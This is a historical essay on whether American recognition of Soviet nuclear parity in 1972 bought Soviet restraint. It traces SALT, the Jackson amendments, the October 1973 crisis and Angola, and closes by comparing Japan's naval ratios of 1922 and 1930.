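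Green replies that busy leaders seldom discuss such calculations, that much of the analysis is still secret, and that an open plan to undermine Soviet retaliation would have leaked and failed in Congress. He also cites documents written at the time, in which Nixon, Kissinger, Laird, Rogers and others rejected a halt to MIRV testing. They feared that Congress would never let testing resume, even if the Soviet Union cheated. Even Smith agreed that a moratorium might be hard to end.

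Green's documents are better evidence than memoirs and second-hand stories, but they do not settle the question in his favour, because an official who cared about stability could also have feared a moratorium that bound only the United States. Another reviewer, George Perkovich, objects that Green makes his task easier by attacking a weak version of the older theory (Perkovich (2021), in *The Revolution That Failed*).

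Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, read 1,000 pages of American records on the talks and found little strategy of either kind. In Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), he describes confusion, secrecy and an election deadline. He quotes a March 1972 conversation in which Nixon asked whether they wanted submarine missiles in the agreement. Kissinger said he didn't think so, but did not see how they could go against the Joint Chiefs. In July 1970, Kissinger had predicted that a limited agreement would increase the pressure to curtail MIRVs. Someone using SALT to shelter the MIRV programme would hardly have expected that, although he might have accepted it as a risk.

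The evidence for competitive motives is therefore stronger than the evidence for a coherent plan. Smith and Rogers were the most willing to build relations with Moscow on mutual vulnerability, but Nixon and Kissinger kept them out of the decisive conversations. Kissinger delivered the assurance of equality on Nixon's behalf, even though Nixon disliked the strategic parity it described.

The Basic Principles did not forbid any of this competition, and the Soviet Union was developing its own MIRVs. But the administration was telling Moscow that the two countries were equals, though it had assured NATO governments that American weapons were better. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, warned, "We can't now say that that doesn't make any difference."

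### Jackson's demand for equal numbers

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, rejected both the higher Soviet launcher limits and the administration's claim that better American weapons made up for them. In September 1972 Congress approved the Interim Agreement with an amendment he had sponsored, which asked the president not to accept lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones in any later treaty. Because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, 34 senators could enforce this request by voting against a treaty that didn't meet it.

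Jackson also demanded equality, but not the kind Moscow wanted. His amendment covered only intercontinental forces, so it excluded American aircraft in Europe and British and French submarines, which the Soviet Union wanted to count under its principle of equal security. It also ruled out the trade that had made SALT I possible, in which Soviet advantages in numbers offset American advantages in quality. Once the president had declared the two countries equal, his critics could ask why the Soviet Union should have more of any type of weapon.

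The dispute also changed the American negotiating team. After the November election, Smith left and the administration purged his agency. The Joint Chiefs replaced their representative at the talks, General Royal Allison, with a hard-liner, General Edward Rowny, apparently because they doubted Allison was firm enough.

### The equal ceilings of Vladivostok

Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed on a formula that satisfied Jackson's amendment. Each country could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles, counting ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers together, and no more than 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs. In 1972, including launchers under construction, the Soviet Union had about 2,550 delivery vehicles and the United States about 2,160. On those figures, Moscow would have had to give up about 150, while Washington could have added about 240.

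Brezhnev also agreed to leave the forward-based systems out of the treaty and accepted the same totals as the United States without the compensation his negotiators had claimed in 1972.

Brezhnev did keep something of military value. The accord did not limit throw-weight, so the Soviet Union could keep its heavy missiles and fit them with MIRVs. It had deployed its first ICBM with MIRVs only that year, and the ceiling of 1,320 left it plenty of room to deploy more. Equal ceilings were also easier for the Soviet government to accept in 1974 than in 1970, when it was still catching up and had shown no interest in them. Still, dropping the claim about American aircraft was a real concession, and it suggests that Brezhnev thought an agreement with Ford was worth having.

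Ford never turned the accord into a treaty. In Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, Krepon blames the accord's failure on Jackson, Nitze and their allies. Another obstacle was that the two governments disagreed about whether the limits should cover American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire.

### Nitze's case that parity was being lost

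Nitze resigned from the delegation in June 1974, publicly citing the Watergate scandal, though he was also frustrated that the administration would not take his advice. He had served Democratic presidents since the 1940s and knew the technical details better than almost anyone. He objected that the Vladivostok accord equalised the number of missiles but did not reduce the Soviet lead in throw-weight. The SS-18, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1975, could carry ten warheads.

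Nitze set out his argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. It depended on a chain of events, which *The Nitze Scenario*, another chapter of the biography, reconstructs:

- Soviet missiles destroy the American ICBMs in their silos but spare American cities.
- The president can retaliate with submarines and surviving bombers, but Moscow has already evacuated or sheltered the people in its cities.
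- The Soviet Union still has enough weapons to destroy American cities in reply, so the president may choose to surrender.

Nitze thought an attack unlikely. He feared that leaders on both sides would know how such a war might end, so an American president would have to back down in a future crisis, as Khrushchev had over Cuba.

In July 1976 Nitze presented the case to Jimmy Carter, the Democratic presidential candidate, at Carter's mother's home in Georgia. According to Cyrus Vance, later Carter's secretary of state, everyone present agreed that the two forces were roughly equivalent at the time, but they disagreed about the trend. Nitze cited a study projecting that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Vance and others replied that he was assuming the worst about Soviet civil defence and American targeting.

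Later evidence has weakened Nitze's case. Cameron notes that, unknown to Washington, the Soviet Union struggled to make its MIRVs accurate enough to destroy silos. A larger share of Soviet than American forces also sat in fixed silos, so the United States was better placed to threaten a first strike than Nitze allowed. But participants in the 1976 debate didn't have the later evidence, and the SS-18 was large and visible. That year Nitze also joined Team B, a group of outside experts who reviewed the CIA's evidence and accused its analysts of underestimating the Soviet threat. Its report leaked shortly after Carter won the election.

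### Trade, emigration and a word

Jackson's second challenge to the relationship was over trade. In October 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation treatment, meaning the ordinary tariff rates that a country charges most of its trading partners. Jackson and Charles Vanik, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, proposed to deny those rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. They were responding mainly to Soviet restrictions on Jews who wanted to leave, including a heavy tax on educated emigrants.

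Ford signed the Jackson-Vanik amendment into law as part of the Trade Act on 3 January 1975, six weeks after Vladivostok. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement later that month. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though the decline began before the law passed.

The amendment also affected the Soviet Union's standing. The first article of the Basic Principles had listed non-interference in internal affairs alongside equality, and Congress was now making normal trade depend on how Moscow treated its own citizens. Supporters of the amendment could reply that freedom to emigrate was a human right and that the United States had no obligation to offer any country low tariffs. But Brezhnev had presented the relationship at home as one between equals, and an American law now denied his country terms that most of America's trading partners received.

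Ford next dropped the word détente, saying in March 1976 that he no longer used it, and began to speak of "peace through strength". Ronald Reagan, the former governor of California, was challenging him for the Republican nomination and attacking his policy towards Moscow as weak. Ford only narrowly won the nomination, and Carter then repeated several of Reagan's criticisms in the general election. Kissinger later described himself in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* as "a hawk on defense and a dove on SALT", a combination that had made him opponents on both sides.

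Dropping the word changed no treaty or deployment. But if a statement of equality was valuable because an American president was willing to make it publicly, his embarrassment about the policy behind it made the statement less valuable.

### Fears of condominium in Europe and China

American allies had two fears about parity, and reassuring them about one could make the other worse. They feared that the United States would no longer risk its own cities to defend theirs, and that Washington and Moscow would settle European questions between themselves. Cameron traces the second fear to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and let the superpowers keep theirs. Governments in both halves of Europe went along with the treaty but looked for ways to keep some freedom of action.

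The Moscow summit revived that fear, and a second agreement in June 1973 strengthened it. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to consult urgently if relations between them, or between either of them and another country, seemed to risk nuclear war. West European governments depended on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet armies attacked, and some wondered whether Washington would now consult Moscow before defending them. After the Middle East war that October, the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that the superpowers had treated Europe as a "non-person".

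Washington reassured its allies partly by improving its weapons. Cameron argues that successive administrations did this to hold the alliance together, even where the military benefit was doubtful. Nixon told the National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter". Talmadge and colleagues' roundtable adds a qualification from Green, who found that European governments in the 1970s often worried more about weapons in Europe than about the intercontinental balance. In 1979 NATO responded to new Soviet medium-range missiles by planning to deploy its own while offering Moscow talks. Recognizing parity in intercontinental weapons had therefore left the allies wanting more American protection against medium-range ones.

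China objected for different reasons. It had opened relations with Washington largely to gain a counterweight to Moscow, so every sign of US-Soviet partnership made the opening less valuable. Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in April 1974 that any collusion between the superpowers could only be partial and temporary, while their rivalry was permanent. Mao was blunter in private, complaining to Kissinger in October 1975 that the United States was using China's shoulders to reach Moscow.

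Chinese officials also followed the quarrels in Washington. In July 1974, China's envoy mentioned press reports of an American admiral's attacks on Kissinger's arms control policy. Kissinger joked that they scared him too, and that his country did not send its military leaders "off to the provinces".

### How recognition can be withdrawn

A president can recognise another country as an equal on his own authority. Nixon did not need a vote to travel to Moscow or sign the Basic Principles. But he did not control much of what Moscow expected to follow. Congress set tariffs and weapons budgets, the Senate could reject a treaty, and a future president could describe the relationship however he liked.

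Congress and presidents could weaken the 1972 declaration without repealing it. Congress could refuse the Soviet Union ordinary terms of trade while leaving the word "equality" in place, and presidents could stop defending the policy when an opponent made it a campaign issue. The ABM Treaty survived the decade. It was harder to undo because the Senate had approved it and it bound later presidents unless they formally withdrew.

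Publicity makes recognition valuable but also helps those who oppose it. The summit and signed declaration showed both foreign governments and American voters that the Soviet Union had become America's equal. If Nixon had accepted parity quietly, he would have given Jackson less to attack but also Brezhnev less to show at home.

Soviet officials noticed the American government's weakness. In November 1973, after a blunt conversation with Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, Nitze and a State Department colleague concluded that Moscow would stall as long as Watergate weighed on Nixon. In January 1975 Kissinger told Nitze that Ambassador Dobrynin had said the Kremlin's leaders did not consider the Ford administration reliable. Dobrynin was complaining about congressional investigations of American intelligence agencies, and Kissinger, who blamed Congress for many of his difficulties, had his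 own reasons for repeating the complaint. Still, Moscow rejected the trade agreement that same month.

If a government doubts that recognition will last, it has less reason to show restraint in return. It may take what it can while recognition lasts, or ask for benefits that are harder to reverse, such as a ratified treaty or credits it can spend at once. The government that granted recognition may then conclude that its rival never intended to keep its side of the bargain, which strengthens the critics who already wanted to withdraw recognition.

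## What did the United States get in return?

The United States could have gained Soviet compliance with arms agreements and Soviet restraint in conflicts elsewhere from the 1972 summit. Moscow largely kept the agreements, and some lasted much longer than planned. Evidence of restraint is harder to find, and by the end of 1975 American officials were accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the promises it had signed along with the declaration of equality.

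### How long the agreements lasted

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and it did so in June 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would continue to observe it while they negotiated a replacement. Carter and Brezhnev signed that replacement, SALT II, which set equal ceilings, in June 1979. The Senate never approved it, but both countries broadly kept to its limits until late 1986, when President Reagan let American forces exceed them. Some form of launcher limits was therefore in effect for about fourteen years. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a working paper on the Nixon administration and MIRVs, describes the Interim Agreement as an imperfect milestone for détente. Both countries added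 thousands of warheads while respecting the limits on launchers.

On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which is the least famous of that week's agreements but has outlasted the others. Their warships and aircraft had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and had sometimes collided. The navies promised to keep their distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. Their officers met every year to review complaints. Russia took the Soviet Union's place in the agreement in 1991. The Republic of Agora (2023), a website that carries essays on security policy, lists this agreement with SALT I among measures meant to reduce friction and make confrontation less likely.

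Each government accused the other of cheating on the arms agreements. At a Kremlin meeting in March 1974, Brezhnev complained to Kissinger about covers the United States had put over about 500 of its missile silos, according to the Office of the Historian's record. The covers made it harder for Soviet satellites to see what was happening inside, and the Soviet government had protested twice. Kissinger answered that the U.S. government had ordered the practice stopped. Brezhnev said it was still going on, and Kissinger promised to check.

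The United States complained about new Soviet missiles and, later, a radar. The SS-19 was much larger than the SS-11 it replaced, and the Soviet Union put it into silos built for light missiles. This violated only the American definition of a "heavy" missile, which Moscow had never accepted, but critics in Washington called it a breach. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted they had fallen behind in dismantling old launchers to make room for new submarines, and they caught up within months.

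The radar near Krasnoyarsk was more serious. The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its own territory, facing outwards, so that neither could use them to guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites found that the Soviets had built a large one deep in Siberia, facing across Soviet territory. Moscow denied any violation until 1989, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

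This is a good record for agreements between rivals, but recognition probably contributed little to it. Moscow already wanted limits on missile defences before the summit because it feared American technology. Cameron quotes the international relations scholar Hedley Bull, who noted at the time that the arms accords served a joint superpower interest in maintaining "the existing distribution of power". A government with such an interest would have kept the treaties whether or not Nixon had signed a statement of equality.

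Brezhnev connected missile numbers with the U.S.-Soviet relationship. In the March 1974 meeting, he told Kissinger that he would not care whether the United States had 2,000 or 3,000 missiles, because the two countries had agreed in good faith not to use nuclear weapons. He then complained that American officials kept making speeches about the need to be stronger and that Congress kept raising the military budget, which he considered a violation of their understandings. Kissinger replied that Nixon had said only that the United States would not be number two.

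### The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War

Brezhnev had asked for an agreement not to use nuclear weapons and got only part of what he wanted. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Real Question*, a journalist's account of the 1973 summit, Kissinger told reporters that Brezhnev had put the subject on the agenda at the end of the Moscow summit. It was the third time Moscow had raised it, and Washington had turned it down twice.

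Moscow originally proposed a treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. This would have removed the American nuclear threat on which NATO's defence relied. In July 1972 American officials therefore asked how the treaty would apply in three situations. Dobrynin delivered the answers to Kissinger on 7 September, in a note published as the State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*:

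- If either power attacked the other's allies in Europe with conventional weapons, the other could use nuclear weapons to defend them. But both should "localize" this use and do nothing to make their own countries targets.
- If a war in the Middle East involved states to which neither power had treaty obligations, neither could use nuclear weapons against the other to help them.
- If Soviet or American troops entered India and seriously upset the global balance, neither could use nuclear weapons against the other.

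The first answer would have let a nuclear war destroy Germany while sparing Russia and the United States. The other two would have removed the American nuclear threat from any contest over the Middle East or Asia. The Soviet leaders wrote that the treaty would otherwise be "almost pointless".

For Moscow, equality in this case meant freedom from American nuclear threats and a special arrangement with Washington to stop third countries from dragging the two powers into war. At Zavidovo in May 1973, Brezhnev told Kissinger that Moscow and Washington had a joint responsibility to stop China's nuclear programme. Kissinger replied that the United States recognised no such responsibility. Dobrynin later assured Kissinger that Brezhnev had been serious.

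Rather than reject the treaty outright, Kissinger rewrote it with secret help from a British diplomat, Sir Thomas Brimelow. British officials code-named the exercise Hullabaloo. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Britain's Cabinet Secretary told the prime minister that he saw no American intention to harm the alliance, but that the declaration might harm it anyway.

According to the Office of the Historian, Kissinger explained his changes to Chinese diplomats at a secret meeting in the White House in mid-May 1973. He had insisted that any promise the two powers made to each other also apply to their conduct towards third countries. The goal of never using nuclear weapons would depend on both powers giving up the use of any force. They would have to consult only when they might go to war with each other or when one of them threatened a third country. The text would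 also protect commitments made in letters and communiqués as well as in treaties, so it would cover the American understandings with Beijing.

Kissinger told the Chinese that he wanted to gain time and to create a legal obligation for Moscow to consult before taking military action. If Moscow attacked China without consulting, the United States would have a basis for a joint response. The Chinese suspected him of colluding with Moscow, so he had reason to stress the anti-Soviet uses of the text, but the changes he described do appear in the final version. He also gave the Chinese every draft, which he said nobody else knew. Brezhnev thought he was negotiating privately with his only equal, but a British diplomat was helping to write the American text and the Chinese were reading both sides' proposals.

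Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. It made removing the danger of nuclear war "an objective of their policies" but did not oblige either country to refrain from using nuclear weapons. The two governments promised not to threaten or use force against each other, each other's allies or any other country, in circumstances that might endanger peace. In his memoirs, Kissinger called the result a "somewhat banal statement".

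Washington nonetheless thought Moscow had promised it something. In a press briefing reproduced by CVCE (2003), a research centre on European integration, Kissinger said that preventing nuclear war presupposed avoiding military confrontation and situations that could worsen relations. On this reading, Moscow had agreed to general good behaviour. Yet Kissinger at first gave reporters the impression that the agreement was "non-binding", and later tried to take this back.

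Brezhnev had not received what he wanted. In November 1974 he proposed to Ford a new treaty under which neither country would use nuclear weapons against the other or anyone else, according to an online archive's summary of the memorandum of their conversation.

### The October 1973 war

Brezhnev's visit to the United States in June 1973 also showed how little say Washington wanted him to have in the Middle East. Israel had occupied Egyptian and Syrian land since 1967, and Moscow armed both Arab countries. After the visit, Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador that the Soviets had raised the region every day but "we avoided it until Wednesday", according to the White House memorandum of their conversation.

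On the last evening, at Nixon's house in San Clemente, California, Brezhnev demanded an immediate meeting with the president, who was asleep. In a memoir passage included in the Nixon Library's *June 23, 1973*, Kissinger called this "a gross breach of protocol" and a ploy to catch Nixon without his advisers. Brezhnev pressed for agreed principles on an Israeli withdrawal, warning that war might otherwise follow, but did not get them. According to JTA's news report *U.S. and S.U. Issue Joint Communique*, the two governments admitted in the final communiqué that they had come nowhere near agreeing on a settlement, though they promised not to let the region bring them into conflict.

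Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and flown the families of Soviet citizens out of both countries, but they did not tell Washington. American critics of détente thought this plainly broke the promise to consult. Moscow could answer that it had warned Nixon in June, and that an equal power did not betray its clients' war plans. The Soviet Union and the United States then airlifted arms to their clients.

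They also tried to end the war together. On 20 October, while Kissinger was flying to Moscow, Brezhnev sent Nixon a letter about a "radical solution" to the conflict, which Dobrynin recorded in his journal (*Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, 1973). Nixon was interested, and was briefly willing to give Brezhnev something close to the partnership he had asked for. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Nixon instructed Kissinger to arrange a joint US-Soviet effort to enforce a peace settlement, and that Kissinger was shocked and refused.

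Kissinger and Brezhnev agreed instead on a ceasefire resolution, which the Security Council adopted on 22 October. Kissinger then went to Israel and gave what the Archive describes as a "virtual green light" for Israeli violations of the ceasefire. Israeli troops kept advancing and trapped Egypt's Third Army. On 23 October Brezhnev (1973), in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, protested over the hotline that too much was at stake, including U.S.-Soviet relations. Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, but he promised to insist that Israel respect it.

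The message that caused the crisis reached Washington at 10 p.m. on 24 October. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Nixon refused, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He appealed to an understanding "which we value highly—that is to act jointly", and argued that every supporter of détente would welcome such an example.

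Brezhnev had grounds for the request. The ceasefire was a US-Soviet agreement, Israel was breaking it, and both powers had promised four months earlier to consult urgently in a crisis of this kind. He believed equality entitled the Soviet Union to help enforce what it had helped negotiate. Washington saw his threat to use force as a breach of Moscow's promise never to make such a threat in a crisis like this. Kissinger also wanted to keep Soviet troops out of the Middle East, even as part of a joint force.

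The tone also offended Kissinger. In his memoirs he objected to the curt salutation, "Mr. President", and to Brezhnev's demand for an immediate reply. He and Haig, by then Nixon's chief of staff, also thought Moscow was exploiting the Watergate scandal. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," Kissinger told Haig that night. According to the Nixon Foundation (2014), the administration also thought the Soviets were trying to shore up their declining influence with the Arab states. In the same call, Haig began to tell Kissinger what the Soviets "genuinely believe" about the Israelis, but the published transcript breaks off mid-sentence.

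Senior officials met without Nixon and put American forces around the world on DEFCON III, a higher state of readiness than usual in peacetime. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon later defended the decision by citing the threat of unilateral steps and said that Washington had taken Brezhnev's "serious words" seriously. He also refused to accept observers from any country outside the United Nations framework. In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, Dobrynin (1973) reports Brezhnev's complaint that Israeli aircraft were still bombing the Egyptian city of Ismailia when a letter arrived from Nixon saying that Israel had ceased fire.

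The Soviet Union did not send troops to fight. The alert may have deterred it, but Brezhnev may also have been bluffing, and American pressure on Israel soon removed his reason to intervene.

### Shut out of the Middle East

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired a peace conference in Geneva that December, but it adjourned after two days. Kissinger conducted the real negotiations by flying between Middle Eastern capitals. With little Soviet involvement, he arranged agreements between Egypt and Israel in January 1974 and September 1975, and between Syria and Israel in May 1974.

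Brezhnev complained to Kissinger about this treatment in March 1974. He asked that the two governments cooperate fully in the region and "not simply inform each other". Kissinger assured him that the United States was prepared to cooperate and did not seek unilateral advantage, which both countries had renounced in the Basic Principles. He also agreed that they should coordinate their moves, but then continued to negotiate without the Soviet Union.

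For the United States, this was a great success. President Anwar Sadat willingly moved Egypt, the most important Arab state, from the Soviet camp to the American one. Washington could reasonably say that it had no duty to give Moscow a role that Egypt no longer wanted it to have. But the United States had gained at Soviet expense in a region where both had promised restraint. Radchenko told ChinaTalk that after losing Egypt, Soviet officials suspected almost every friendly government in the region of planning to change sides. In his view, they invaded Afghanistan in 1979 mainly because they feared that its leader, Hafizullah Amin, would "do a Sadat".

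### Angola, 1975

Angola was a Portuguese colony until 11 November 1975. After a coup in Lisbon in April 1974, Portugal decided to leave, and three armed movements competed to replace it. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the MPLA. The United States, China and neighbouring Zaire backed the FNLA. UNITA, in the south, later received South African and American help. In January 1975 the movements agreed to share power, but the agreement soon collapsed.

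The outside powers kept raising their commitments, and each could cite its opponents' actions as justification. In January 1975 a White House committee approved $300,000 for the FNLA. Soviet arms deliveries to the MPLA grew that spring. In July Ford approved a covert programme that eventually cost about $32 million. South African troops invaded in October, and Cuban combat troops began arriving in large numbers in November. In December the Senate voted to cut off the covert American money. By the spring of 1976 more than 30,000 Cuban soldiers had arrived, with Soviet weapons and some Soviet transport, and the MPLA had won.

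Kissinger accused Moscow of violating the Basic Principles by intervening in Angola. Angola was thousands of miles from the Soviet Union, which had no historic interest there, so he considered the intervention an attempt to gain unilateral advantage through a Cuban army. He thought Moscow had promised Washington that neither power would exploit a local conflict in this way.

Soviet leaders did not think they had promised this. Arbatov wrote in 1973 that the struggle between the two systems would continue, and in February 1976 Brezhnev told a party congress that détente did not change the laws of class struggle. They also saw no reason for an equal of the United States to stay out of Africa when American money was already there. They thought that since the United States could arrange Egypt's affairs without them, they were free to arm an Angolan movement on their own.

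American officials treated the Cuban army as a tool of the Soviet Union, but Piero Gleijeses, a historian who worked in the Cuban archives, later found that Fidel Castro had decided to send troops without asking Moscow. This weakens the charge that Moscow planned the intervention, though Cuba could not have sustained so large a force without Soviet help. The American complaint was also weaker than it seemed to the public, because the United States had been funding one of the sides since January and few Americans knew it.

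Kissinger had told Soviet leaders that their conduct in Africa would damage the whole relationship, but he still travelled to Moscow in January 1976 to continue the arms talks. He wanted SALT II because he thought it served American interests, and he was unwilling to give it up over Angola.

### Did equality rule out restraint?

Radchenko argues that the trade could not have worked, so he does not blame its failure on bad luck or bad faith. Moscow wanted to be the kind of power the United States was, one that armed its clients, sent forces abroad and did not let other governments set limits on what it did. If the Soviet Union had given up these freedoms in exchange for being called an equal, it would no longer have been equal. In the conclusion of his book, quoted by ChinaTalk, he writes that "being accepted as America's equal meant rejecting external constraints on foreign policy behavior".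 The passage is about Khrushchev, but he applied the same reasoning to Brezhnev in the interview.

Radchenko's example is Vietnam. Nixon wanted Moscow to push Hanoi towards a settlement in return for better relations. Radchenko says Soviet leaders loved being honoured as a co-equal superpower, but a superpower is supposed to have clients and not force them to surrender. They saw no contradiction in arming North Vietnam while receiving Nixon in Moscow.

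The argument fits Angola closely, but it goes too far if it means that no equal can accept limits. The ABM Treaty stopped both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles, and the incidents at sea agreement set rules of conduct for both navies. Neither lowered the Soviet Union's rank, because the United States accepted the same rules. Nixon and Kissinger never offered to accept the same limits as Moscow in the Middle East or Africa, so Radchenko's reasoning is strongest against the bargain Washington had in mind, in which Moscow would restrain itself and the United States would remain free to decide when to intervene.

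Alexander George, an American political scientist who studied how the superpowers tried to prevent crises, criticised the Basic Principles on different grounds. In *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983), he argued that they gave a false impression of agreement on rules of conduct. The two governments had used general wording to cover a disagreement about what it allowed, especially in the Third World. This made later disputes worse, because each government believed the other had broken a promise.

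If George is right, the drafters needed clearer rules, worked out region by region. Radchenko's criticism implies that an attempt to write such rules would have failed, because Moscow would never have signed a list of places where it could not help its friends.

The October 1973 crisis is some evidence for Radchenko's view. The agreement signed that June specifically required urgent consultation, and the two leaders consulted by letter and hotline several times in two days. A nuclear alert still followed, because Brezhnev wanted Soviet troops in Egypt and Kissinger would not accept them there. Clearer wording would not have removed that conflict. Angola is better evidence for George's view. Nobody had discussed what restraint meant in a collapsing colony, and Washington seems not to have pressed Moscow about this until the autumn of 1975, when both were already deeply involved.

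### Who broke the bargain?

One reply to both men is that the bargain was never fairly tested, because Washington did not keep its side. Kissinger let Israel violate a ceasefire he had just negotiated with Brezhnev, promised to coordinate with Moscow in the Middle East but did not, and funded a faction in Angola. Congress withheld the normal trade terms that Nixon had promised. A Soviet official could conclude that the Americans regarded equality as a courtesy and that Moscow would have to take what it was owed as an equal.

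The order of events weakens this reply. Moscow kept its clients' war plans from Washington in October 1973, before the broken ceasefire and Moscow's exclusion from the peace talks. It had also never stopped arming North Vietnam. American conduct may have made Soviet leaders less willing to hold back in Angola, but their restraint had been only partial before then.

Radchenko himself offers another reason for the change in Soviet policy. Brezhnev was active until about 1974, when his health failed, and by the late 1970s he decided very little. At his 1979 summit with Carter in Vienna, he read from prepared sheets and asked his aides what to say next. Other institutions made policy in his place. The Defence Ministry promoted schemes in the Third World and resisted disarmament. Brezhnev had previously kept the Communist Party's International Department, whose job was to promote revolutions,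 from setting policy. In 1972 he had also pushed through the summit with Nixon against the bureaucracy's wishes, but after 1974 nobody could override the bureaucracy in this way.

The claim that a healthy Brezhnev could have kept the International Department out of Africa is hard to reconcile with Radchenko's view that the trade could never have worked, because it implies that a Soviet Union that felt itself America's equal could have chosen restraint. Both can be partly true, since a strong leader might insist on his freedom to intervene but choose not to use it. But illness does not explain Brezhnev's threat in October 1973 to act alone in Egypt. When he wrote it, he was still vigorous and was the leader most committed to partnership with Nixon.

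### Restraint that nobody could see

The United States may also have received more than it noticed. Restraint is hard to see because an observer has to guess what a government would otherwise have done. Soviet leaders did not send troops to Egypt, their most important Arab client, and they accepted its loss without using force.

The Republic of Agora says Soviet officials learned not to cross American red lines after Khrushchev tried to put missiles in Cuba, while American officials avoided challenging interests the Kremlin considered vital. But the Soviets learned this in 1962, when the United States was clearly superior, so they more likely learned it from fear than from recognition of parity. Fear could also explain why Soviet troops stayed out of Egypt after the alert.

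The rise in Soviet activity after 1974 is just as hard to interpret. By then the Soviet Union had more ships and transport aircraft for distant operations than in the 1960s, and the end of the Portuguese empire had created a new opening. Moscow might have intervened in Angola in 1975 regardless of what Nixon signed in 1972, and it might have done more elsewhere if he had signed nothing.

The clearest case of Soviet restraint in these years is Brezhnev's decision to go ahead with the Moscow summit after Nixon mined Haiphong. The mining came three weeks before the two leaders signed the Basic Principles, when Nixon could still withhold the recognition Brezhnev wanted.

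## What happened when equality was refused, or granted only in form?

Nixon gave Brezhnev a statement of equality, so the Soviet case cannot show what a refusal would have done. Japan asked the United States and Britain for naval equality in 1934, and both refused. After 1991, Western governments gave Russia a seat at their summits and a council with NATO, but little influence over the decisions it cared about most. If recognition itself produces restraint, Japan should have been uncooperative as long as a treaty ranked it below the United States and Britain, and Russia should have become more cooperative as it gained seats.

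### The ratio of 1922

At the Washington Conference of 1921 and 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that dominated naval warfare. The treaty fixed American, British and Japanese tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). Unlike the Soviet Union under the Interim Agreement, Japan received the lower number.

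The Japanese navy had wanted a fleet with 70 percent of the American tonnage. According to the political scientist Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, its planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defending one. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's, which was too little for a safe attack. At 60 percent, it would be 67 percent stronger.

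Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 percent anyway. Japan was struggling to pay for its own battleship programme and could not match further American building, and he saw no country except the United States that could lend it money. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out that Kato also recognised that the Americans would have to reduce their fleet. The treaty also barred new American fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, which left the American fleet without a strong base near Japan and partly made up for the lower ratio.

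In 1919 the peace conference at Versailles had rejected Japan's proposal to write racial equality into the Covenant of the League of Nations. Oh argues that Japanese leaders accepted a smaller navy partly because a place among the leading naval powers would raise Japan's standing. The delegates wanted to shed Japan's reputation for militarism, and they reported home that the Americans had tried "not to hurt our feelings or honor". But Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who led the opposition within the navy, believed that a sovereign state had a right to an equal fleet. He saw the ratio as a humiliation as well as a military danger.

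### Eight years of restraint

The Immigration Act of 1924 gave the opponents another grievance. It barred Japanese immigrants from the United States, ending an informal arrangement under which Tokyo itself had restricted emigration. Protests spread across Japan, but Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijuro refused to press the matter because he believed that no protest would change American policy. In 1928, most members of a navy research committee still thought the Washington treaty had benefited Japan.

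The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan received about 69 percent of the American tonnage in these categories overall, close to its navy's target. It received only 60 percent in heavy cruisers but full parity in submarines, at 52,700 tons. The Japanese naval staff disliked the submarine figure because it wanted about 78,000 tons to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific. If the staff had cared mainly about rank, it should have welcomed the one category in which Japan was equal.

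The public supported the treaty at first, and a cheering crowd met the returning negotiators at Tokyo Station in June 1930. But within four years the government was demanding parity.

### Blocked status or a change of power at home?

The political scientist Steven Ward explains the change through status. In his account, as Oh summarises it, a rising state may conclude that others will never accept its claim to rank. Moderate leaders then struggle to defend cooperation, while hardliners gain support for rejecting the whole international order. Japan had reason to conclude that others would never accept its claim, because white governments had treated its people as inferior in 1919 and 1924.

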